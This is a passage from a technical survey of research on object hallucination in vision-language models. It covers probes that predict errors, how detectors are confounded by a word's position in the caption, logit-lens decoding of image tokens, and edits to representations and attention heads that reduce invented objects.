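For the fill-in exercise, the researchers hid the object words in each caption and trained the model to restore them. This reduced CHAIR_s on COCO by 17.4% (from 10.9 to 9.0), while hiding random words reduced it by only 1.7%. But the hidden words came from COCO's and NoCaps' object lists, which CHAIR also uses to find errors, so it's unclear whether the model also became more reliable about objects not on them.

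### Predicting an error before the first word

A detector estimates when a model's output will be wrong, without changing the model. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) tried to do this before the model had written anything. They collected 10,000 questions about images from six benchmarks and had eight VLMs answer them. GPT-4 then compared each answer with the correct one and labelled whether it contained a hallucination. These labels matched those of human judges on 97% of a sample of 200.

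For each model, they trained small neural networks as probes on three kinds of activation: the average output of the image encoder before the projector, the language model's state at the last image token, and its state at the last token of the question, just before the answer. They read both language-model states at the first layer, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up, and at the last layer.

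The researchers report AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The middle two columns of scores are for the last layer:

| Model | Image encoder | Last image token | Last question token | Last question token, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.674 | 0.596 | 0.935 | 0.935 (last) |
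| FastVLM 7B | 0.683 | 0.703 | 0.614 | 0.672 (first) |
| LLaVA-Next 8B | 0.611 | 0.627 | 0.903 | 0.905 (three quarters) |
| Molmo 7B | 0.683 | 0.687 | 0.919 | 0.937 (half) |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.787 | 0.668 | 0.915 | 0.922 (three quarters) |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.770 | 0.738 | 0.896 | 0.926 (half) |
| Phi-4 VL 5.6B | 0.617 | 0.774 | 0.903 | 0.931 (three quarters) |
| SmolVLM2 2.2B | 0.724 | 0.689 | 0.901 | 0.927 (three quarters) |

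In seven of the eight models, the last question token gave by far the best predictions, usually from the middle layers upwards. Kogilathota and colleagues suggest that the last layers mainly serve to choose the next word and lose some of the other information. They don't explain why FastVLM is an exception.

These scores may overstate how much the models' states reveal about individual errors. About two thirds of the questions had yes-or-no answers. The model's first word is computed from the state at the last question token, so for those questions the probe could detect the model's answer almost directly. If "yes" were wrong more often than "no", the probe could beat chance just by detecting a coming "yes". The researchers report no baseline that predicts errors from the model's answer alone.

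The probe may also detect types of question that the model often gets wrong. The average error rate was about 47% for questions on sequences of events and about 7% for questions on attributes such as colour. In Qwen2.5-VL, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4, the probe already scored 0.86 at the first layer, before the model could do much to compare the question with the image, though in LLaVA-Next and SmolVLM2 it was at chance there. Differences between question types can't explain all of the probe's success, because its average score within attribute questions alone was 0.863. Within questions on sequences of events, it was 0.456, slightly worse than guessing.

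A probe with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms when errors are rare. At the threshold that gave the best balance, the probe for Gemma 3 caught 70.8% of hallucinations, but only about 57% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. A system that refused to answer whenever the probe flagged a hallucination would withhold many correct answers.

### Why attention to the image is misleading

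Earlier studies reported that VLMs pay less attention to the image tokens when they name a hallucinated object, as one might expect if they invent the object out of habit. These studies used the pattern to detect hallucinations, but Zohrabi and colleagues found that it depends on how one averages the data.

They examined captions that LLaVA-1.5 wrote for 5,000 COCO images. Averaged over all object words, attention to the image was higher for real objects than for hallucinated ones. But when they compared words at the same position in the caption, hallucinated objects received as much attention or more at most positions. The two results are compatible because attention to the image falls as the caption gets longer, and hallucinated objects tend to come late. A table with invented numbers shows how the direction can reverse:

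| Position in caption | Real objects: number | Real objects: average attention | Hallucinated objects: number | Hallucinated objects: average attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 800 | 0.30 | 20 | 0.32 |
| Late | 200 | 0.10 | 80 | 0.12 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.26 | 100 | 0.16 |

Hallucinated objects receive more attention than real ones in both the early and late parts of the caption. They receive less overall because most of them appear in the late part, where attention is low for every word. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

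Repetition distorts the comparison in a similar way. Models attend more to the image when they first mention an object, and they repeat real objects more often than hallucinated ones. At any given position, hallucinated objects are therefore more likely to be first mentions, which raises their average attention. Among first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention between real and hallucinated objects largely disappeared. Average attention mostly reflects a word's position and whether the object has already been mentioned, rather than whether the object is in the image.

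### Correcting for position and repetition

Position and repetition are still useful for predicting errors, so Zohrabi and colleagues kept them in their detector, HaloProbe, but learned their effect separately. One network, f, receives the internal signals along with the word's position and repetition. It is trained on data balanced so that real and hallucinated objects are equally common at each position and number of repetitions. Since position and repetition alone can't predict the answer in this data, f has to use the internal signals. A second network, g, receives only position and repetition, and learns from the natural data how often an object at a given position and number of repetitions is real.

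Let s stand for the internal signals and c for the word's position and repetition. Because both classes are equally common in the balanced data, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{f}{1-f}=\frac{P(s\mid \text{real},\,c)}{P(s\mid \text{hallucinated},\,c)}$$

This ratio measures how much better the internal signals fit a real object than a hallucinated one. Multiplying it by the natural odds g/(1−g) gives the odds that the object is real, or, as a probability,

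$$P(\text{real}\mid s,\,c)=\frac{fg}{fg+(1-f)(1-g)}$$

Suppose the internal signals look somewhat suspicious, with f = 0.3. For a word early in the caption, where 95% of objects are real, the object has an 89% chance of being real (0.285/(0.285 + 0.035)). For a late word, where only 60% are real, the chance falls to 39% (0.18/(0.18 + 0.28)), so the same signals now indicate a probable hallucination.

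The internal signals include the average and the spread of the attention that each of LLaVA-1.5's 1,024 heads pays to its 20 most attended image tokens, both when the model writes the word and one step later. HaloProbe also uses three measures of the model's confidence in its choice of word. Zohrabi and colleagues replaced some of these inputs with random noise to find out which mattered:

| Inputs kept | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) |
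|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6 | 50.1 |
| Position and repetition | 83.9 | 81.7 |
| Attention and confidence | 88.1 | 92.1 |
| All | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The accuracy figures mean little, since a detector that labels every object real is right 84.6% of the time (first row). AUROC is more informative, and it shows that internal signals improve detection a lot beyond what position and repetition achieve. However, attention also varies with position, so a detector could infer position from attention alone. Network f still reached 87.7% in a test that addressed this by balancing the data by position, so individual heads carry information about hallucination that averaging over all heads hides.

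The correction only partly protects against a change in where errors occur. The researchers built a test from unusual cases, with hallucinated objects near the start of captions and real ones near the end. HaloProbe was right 62.3% of the time, compared with 52.7% for a detector trained in the ordinary way and 50% for guessing.

HaloProbe can also be used to correct captions. When GPT-5 deleted the objects that HaloProbe had flagged, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 51.6% to 17.6% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 24.8% to 12.2% for the newer Qwen3-VL. F1, which also penalises leaving out real objects, hardly changed for either model. However, HaloProbe's training and this test both used CHAIR's labels on COCO images, so the results may be worse for objects outside COCO's 80 categories.

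### Do detectors work on other models and images?

Chen and colleagues asked what seven existing detectors respond to. Each calculates a score for an object word from signals the VLM produces while writing, without training a probe. The researchers compared the detectors with a rule that looks at neither the image nor the words and simply treats later objects as more suspicious. These are AUROC scores in percent on 5,000 COCO images, for five of the six VLMs and six of the seven detectors:

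| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 13B | InstructBLIP 7B | Qwen3-VL 8B | InternVL2 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 83.2 | 88.5 | 73.9 | 77.0 | 72.2 |
| Attention to the image (SVAR) | 81.4 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 81.0 | 76.2 |
| Attention to the caption so far (PAS) | 83.4 | 89.1 | 77.1 | 78.8 | 74.9 |
| Similarity to image tokens and prompt (GLSim) | 82.8 | 86.3 | 64.7 | 79.2 | 80.2 |
| Similarity to image tokens (Contextual Lens) | 82.3 | 86.7 | 67.4 | 69.6 | 53.9 |
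| Image tokens decoded into words (Internal Confidence) | 74.8 | 88.1 | 69.1 | 77.1 | 69.8 |
| Uncertainty about the next word (entropy) | 73.6 | 82.5 | 68.5 | 65.8 | 67.3 |

On LLaVA-1.5, the position rule does about as well as the best detectors. How well some detectors work also depends heavily on the model. Contextual Lens works well on LLaVA-1.5 but performs close to chance on Gemma 4, and GLSim is the best detector for Gemma 4 but the worst for Qwen3-VL.

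A detector can match the position rule without relying on position, so Chen and colleagues edited the captions to test for this. For objects in the fifth sentence or later, they deleted the earlier sentences, which moved the object to the start but also removed content. As a control, they replaced those sentences with text unrelated to the image, which removed the content but kept the object late in the caption. In LLaVA-1.5 13B, position accounted for about 98% of the drop in scores for PAS, 93% for SVAR, 67% for GLSim and 20% for Contextual Lens.

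The researchers then kept LLaVA-1.5's captions but replaced the images with plain grey ones. A detector that uses the image should no longer tell real objects from hallucinated ones. Internal Confidence and the two detectors based on the model's output probabilities fell to chance or below, but SVAR and PAS did almost as well as before. SVAR sums the attention paid to image tokens, yet it hardly depends on what the image shows. On a few other VLMs, some detectors were sensitive to both position and the image.

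The researchers also used grey images to separate two sources of error. If the model still predicted the hallucinated word when a grey image replaced the picture, they attributed the error to language. All five detectors that use internal activations or attention did clearly better on these errors than the two based on output probabilities, but they had no consistent advantage on errors that depended on the picture. This limits their use for finding failures that begin in the image encoder.

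Chen and colleagues also report that their findings hold on a second dataset, Objects365, and on newer VLMs. But models asked to describe an image tend to make their mistakes late in the description, whichever dataset the image comes from, so a detector that relies on position can pass a test on new images without using the images at all. There is less evidence that trained probes work on new kinds of data. Kogilathota and colleagues tested HALP on questions from the same six benchmarks they had trained it on, and neither they nor Zohrabi and colleagues report a test on kinds of object missing from the training data.

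Some detectors contain information that position lacks. Chen and colleagues combined them in a simple classifier for LLaVA-1.5 and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which would be about 0.23 for random scores. Position alone reached 0.51. Adding SVAR and PAS raised this only to 0.53, but Contextual Lens and GLSim raised it to 0.61, Internal Confidence to 0.66, and the two detectors based on output probabilities to 0.71. Entropy, one of these two, was among the weakest detectors by itself but helped catch errors that the others missed.

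The researchers asked LLaVA-1.5 to describe the smallest and least obvious things in the image first. Hallucinations then appeared much earlier in the captions, and SVAR and PAS, which had predicted hallucinations well, fell nearly to chance, even on objects that the model had also mentioned under the usual instructions. A late position in the caption therefore does not cause hallucinations. Chen and colleagues suggest that models usually leave small, hard-to-see objects until last and most often get these wrong.

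The same caution applies to activations. A successful probe shows that they carry information correlated with the error, but that information may not be the cause. It could be the word's position, the difficulty of the object or the model's uncertainty.

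## Reading and editing image tokens to remove hallucinated objects

A detector can flag a hallucinated object without showing which part of the model caused the error. To locate that part, several researchers have traced the image tokens through the language model, decoded them into words and then edited them.

### The logit lens

A language model chooses each word by multiplying a vector from its last layer by an output matrix W_U, which gives one score, or logit, for every word or word piece in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector from an earlier layer:

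$$\text{scores}=W_U\,h_l(k_i)$$

Here h_l(k_i) is the vector of image token i after layer l. The highest-scoring words are the ones the model would be most likely to output from this vector if layer l were the last. Schwettmann and colleagues decoded single neurons in GPT-J in much the same way. VLMs like LLaVA are not trained to produce words at image-token positions, so the method might not have worked there.

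### Where LLaVA keeps an object

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, first tested which image tokens LLaVA-1.5 needs to name an object. They chose simple COCO photographs with one small object of a given kind. They kept an image only if the model named the object and stopped naming it when noise covered the object. This excluded objects the model would have guessed from the rest of the scene.

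They then replaced some image tokens with an average token and counted how many correct answers became wrong. The model had to describe the image, say whether the object was there, or answer an open question such as "What is on the bed?" The last three columns are percentages:

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes or no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's own | 12.6 | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
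| The object's own and adjacent ones | 33.4 | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |
| Those with the highest gradient scores | 40 | 48.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
| Random | 40 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Those with unusually large vectors | 3.1 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 |

Most of the information about a small object is therefore in its own patches and the patches next to them. The outlier tokens, which can hold information about the whole image, hardly matter for this task. The figures for descriptions and yes-or-no questions are all multiples of 1/39 or 1/41, which suggests they come from about 40 images, although 4,318 passed the filter. A second model, LLaVA-Phi, showed the same pattern.

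The logit lens made many image tokens readable in later layers. In 170 photographs with larger objects, an average of 23.7% of an object's patches decoded to its name in the best layer for each image, usually around layer 26 of 33. Other patches decoded to more specific words, such as "diam" (for "diamond") on a patterned sweater. In Qwen2-VL, only 6.5% of patches decoded to the object's name.

The words decoded from image tokens don't always come from the picture. In a photograph of apples, some background tokens decoded to numbers, as if the model had counted the apples. Replacing those tokens didn't change the description, and the numbers still appeared in the decoding. Neo and colleagues suspect that the language model produces the numbers itself.

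They also blocked attention from the object's tokens and their neighbours to the position where LLaVA-1.5 writes its answer. Blocking it in layers 1 to 10 had no effect, while blocking it in layers 15 to 24 lowered performance to 82% of its original level. Blocking it in every layer lowered performance only to 67%. Much of the information must therefore take another route, probably through the words of the question. This fits *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), which describes two stages in LLaVA models, starting with a transfer of more general visual information in the lower layers.

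### Decoding real and hallucinated objects

Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, used the logit lens to check whether the image tokens support an object that the model mentions. They defined the model's internal confidence in object o as the highest probability that any image token gives its name in any layer:

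$$c_o=\max_{l,\,i}\ \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,h_l(k_i)\big)_o$$

For example, InstructBLIP described a man at a table with a plate of chocolate cake, and also mentioned a bowl. Its internal confidence was 99.8% for the cake, 94.2% for the table, 25.5% for the man and 0.4% for the bowl. The researchers later chose a threshold of 20% for this model, so they would count the bowl as hallucinated but not the man, who is just above the threshold. General words like "person" may score low because the image tokens decode to something more specific, such as "skier".

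On 5,000 COCO images, internal confidence was typically higher for objects in the picture than for absent ones. When used to detect hallucinated objects in captions, it reached an AUROC of 0.83 for InstructBLIP and 0.68 for LLaVA-1.5, compared with 0.55 and 0.47 for the probability the model assigned to the word as it wrote it. In the later comparison by Chen and colleagues, internal confidence detected hallucinations on LLaVA-1.5 less well than a word's position in the text did, but unlike position, it depended on the picture.

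Taking the highest probability for each token separately gives a map of where the object is. For the main object in ImageNet photographs, the maps from LLaVA-1.5 overlapped the correct outlines by 54.3% on average, compared with 39.3% for maps of the language model's attention. Splitting the output of the same CLIP encoder by patch, as Gandelsman and colleagues had done, gave 53.6%. The language model thus preserves an object's location but adds little to what CLIP already provides.

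### Removing an object's direction

To remove an object from a caption, Jiang and colleagues edit the image tokens and let the model write the caption again. Their algorithm, ProjectAway, first runs the object's name through the language model and takes the vector t of its last token at a chosen layer. It then changes every image token k that points partly towards t:

$$k'=k-\alpha\,\frac{\langle k,t\rangle}{\|t\|^2}\,t\qquad\text{if }\langle k,t\rangle>0$$

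Suppose an image token is (3, 1), the hallucinated object "chair" has direction (1, 1), and a real object, "table", has direction (1, 0). The dot product of the token with "chair" is 4 and the squared length of "chair" is 2, so the algorithm subtracts 2α times (1, 1):

| Strength α | Edited token | Dot product with "chair" | Dot product with "table" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1) | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
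| 1.5 | (0, −2) | −2 | 0 |
| 3.5 | (−4, −6) | −10 | −4 |

At a strength of 1, the edited token contains nothing along the "chair" direction. At higher strengths, it points away from "chair". Jiang and colleagues used 1.5 for InstructBLIP and 3.5 for LLaVA-1.5, so their edit erases the object and also gives the model a signal against it. The example also shows how an edit can damage a real object whose direction overlaps with the target's. This side effect should be milder in real image tokens, which have thousands of dimensions, because any one object probably accounts for a much smaller part of them.

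### How many hallucinations the edit removes

To choose the layers, the researchers tried every combination on 500 images whose captions contained hallucinations. They rejected any combination that reduced the number of correctly named objects. The best combination for LLaVA-1.5 was editing layer 19 with a text vector from layer 21, and for InstructBLIP it was editing layer 1 with a text vector from layer 2. Most combinations made InstructBLIP correctly name fewer objects. Stronger edits removed more hallucinations, but very strong edits produced nonsensical captions that named no correct objects.

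They then tested these settings on 5,000 images, using human annotations to decide which objects to remove:

| Model | Targeted hallucinations removed | All hallucinated objects | Correctly named objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 74.3% | 4,545 → 2,672 | 14,178 → 14,189 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 72.8% | 4,372 → 3,348 | 15,053 → 15,061 |

The edit removed nearly three quarters of the hallucinated objects it targeted, but the total number in LLaVA-1.5's captions fell by only 23%. Removing 72.8% of 4,372 objects would leave about 1,200, so roughly 2,100 of the hallucinated objects in the edited captions must be new. The model writes a new caption after the edit, and often seems to replace one invented object with another.

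The number of correctly named objects hardly changed, although the researchers had chosen the settings partly to keep it stable. When they deliberately targeted correctly named objects, only 15.0% disappeared from InstructBLIP's captions and 8.3% from LLaVA-1.5's. They conclude that hallucinated objects are more weakly represented in the image tokens than real ones. These low removal rates also mean that targeting a real object by mistake usually does little harm.

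In practice nobody knows in advance which objects are hallucinated, so Jiang and colleagues combined the edit with their detector and tested it on 500 other images. The number of hallucinated objects fell from 564 to 419 in InstructBLIP, a 25.7% reduction and their best reported result, and from 583 to 444 in LLaVA-1.5, a 23.8% reduction. The models used beam search, which keeps several candidate captions until the end, both with and without the edit. Choosing the most probable word at each step instead gave 512 hallucinated objects in InstructBLIP and 532 in LLaVA-1.5. OPERA, an earlier method that adds a penalty as the model writes, gave 472 and 462, so the edited LLaVA-1.5 captions contained only 4% fewer hallucinated objects than OPERA's.

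The method also worked on two newer models. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 23.8% to 17.2% for LLaVA-NeXT and from 9.2% to 6.6% for Cambrian-1. In both models, the share of real objects mentioned stayed the same to two decimal places, which is surprising if the edits rewrote captions as freely as they did in the older models.

### What the logit lens misses

A token that doesn't decode to "dog" may still contain information about a dog, because the output matrix fits vectors from the last layer and earlier layers may represent the same information differently. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that, for this reason, the logit lens gave implausible predictions for some text-only models.

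Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, measured how much the logit lens misses in VLMs. Their method compares an image token with the vectors that a language model produces, at various layers, for words in about three million image captions, and describes the token by the words with the most similar vectors. GPT-5 judged that at least one of the top five words fitted the image for 68% of image tokens, averaged over 15 VLMs and all layers, compared with 24% for the logit lens. In the early layers of the nine models that Krojer and colleagues trained themselves, the logit lens stayed below 25%.

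The criterion is generous, since a word also counts if it names something elsewhere in the image or is only loosely related to it, but GPT-5 applied the same criterion to both methods. The logit lens also tends to predict the next word. For an image of the written word "couch", it returned "potato", while LatentLens returned "couch".

Image tokens most resembled text vectors from the middle layers of the language model, even before passing through any of its layers. This may explain why projected patches in the GPT-J experiment were no closer to suitable words than random vectors were. That experiment compared the patches with the vectors words have when they enter the model, but a projector may already produce something close to the form words take after several layers of processing. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether these descriptions predict what a VLM will write.

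### Was the information missing or unused?

Internal confidence is usually low for hallucinated objects, so the image tokens often contain little evidence for the object the model names. In those cases the word probably comes from what the language model learned about similar scenes. But the AUROC for LLaVA-1.5 is only 0.68, so many of its hallucinated objects decode about as strongly as real ones. Some of these errors may begin in the image encoder.

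Successful edits can't show which explanation is right, because a strong push away from "chair" could suppress the word whether it came from the image or from the model's learned word associations. Deleting objects from finished captions, as GPT-5 did for HaloProbe, also reduces hallucination without repairing its cause.

Attempts to improve the encoder have had mixed results. Dai and colleagues reduced hallucination by using smaller patches, but not by doing more contrastive training. Adding DINOv2's image tokens to CLIP's hardly helped LLaVA-1.5 on the MMVP test. The encoder clearly contributes to errors, but these experiments don't show how often it is the main cause.

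Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated this in *Encoded but Unused* for questions about an object's colour, material or shape, such as "What is the color of the car?" They tested LLaVA-1.6, which uses a CLIP encoder, and Qwen2.5-VL. For each wrong answer, they checked whether the image tokens contained the correct one. The tokens come before the question, so any answer they contain can't have come from its wording.

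Their probe, VELens, also starts from the logit lens but uses ranks instead of probabilities. For a yellow car, it measures how often "yellow" ranks above other colours on the car's image tokens, then combines the results from all layers. VELens reached an AUROC of 0.97 at recognising the correct colour in LLaVA-1.6, compared with 0.79 for internal confidence. The model can therefore clearly favour the right word over the alternatives even when it gives that word a low probability. The researchers' final estimate combines VELens with a second, attention-based probe that checks whether the model has located the object.

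Both kinds of evidence were present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's. Since a probe can be wrong, Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound for the true share μ:

$$\mu\ \ge\ 1-\frac{P(\text{probe finds no evidence}\mid\text{error})}{P(\text{probe finds no evidence after adding noise}\mid\text{error})}$$

They added noise to the object to weaken the evidence. For LLaVA-1.6, the probe found no evidence in 15.6% of errors. The published bound is about 77.5%, or 1 − 0.156/0.69, which implies that this share rose to about 69% with noise. For Qwen2.5-VL, the bound is 61.0%.

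The bound assumes that the probe detects missing evidence at least as often when the evidence really is missing as when noise hides the object. This could fail if the encoder recognises a banana but misses its colour. The language model might then add "yellow" to the banana's tokens from general knowledge, much as it seems to have added numbers to the picture of apples, and the probe would classify that as visual evidence. Adding noise doesn't test this case, because it hides the banana as well as its colour.

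To check the diagnosis, the researchers increased attention from the text to the object's image tokens in every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports the claim that some errors arise as information passes from image tokens to text. But about three quarters of the errors with evidence remained, so too little attention to the object can't be the whole explanation. The questions were also about real objects. An invented object has no correct colour or shape for the model to overlook, so the percentages don't carry over directly to object hallucination.

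### Changing attention to prevent hallucination

Other researchers have tried to improve how information passes from image to text by changing attention. *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5 consistently attend more to image tokens when the model names real objects. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, looked for the heads responsible for hallucination in the same model. They ranked heads by how much their attention to the image drops around hallucinated words. They then ablated the candidates and measured how the probability of the hallucinated word changed, which left 32 heads. This second step is important because the drops in attention can simply reflect a word's position in the caption.

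They then trained a small adjustment to the weights of these heads and added a controller that acts on the heads while the model writes. On 400 new COCO images, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 37.0% to 23.0%, and the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell from 15.6% to 9.6%. But the share of real objects that the model mentioned also fell, from 78% to 70%.

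These figures imply that roughly 84 of every 100 objects in the original captions were real and 16 were hallucinated. After the intervention, about 76 real and 8 hallucinated objects remained, so the model lost about one real object for each hallucinated one it avoided. Part of the improvement thus comes from mentioning fewer objects, so Sandhu and colleagues report the loss of real objects alongside the reduction in hallucinations.

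More selective interventions may partly avoid this drawback. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) proposes using the logit lens to check each object word against the image tokens as the model writes. The method then sorts suspected hallucinations by type and corrects each type differently. *See Only When Needed* (2026) changes attention only when the context requires it.
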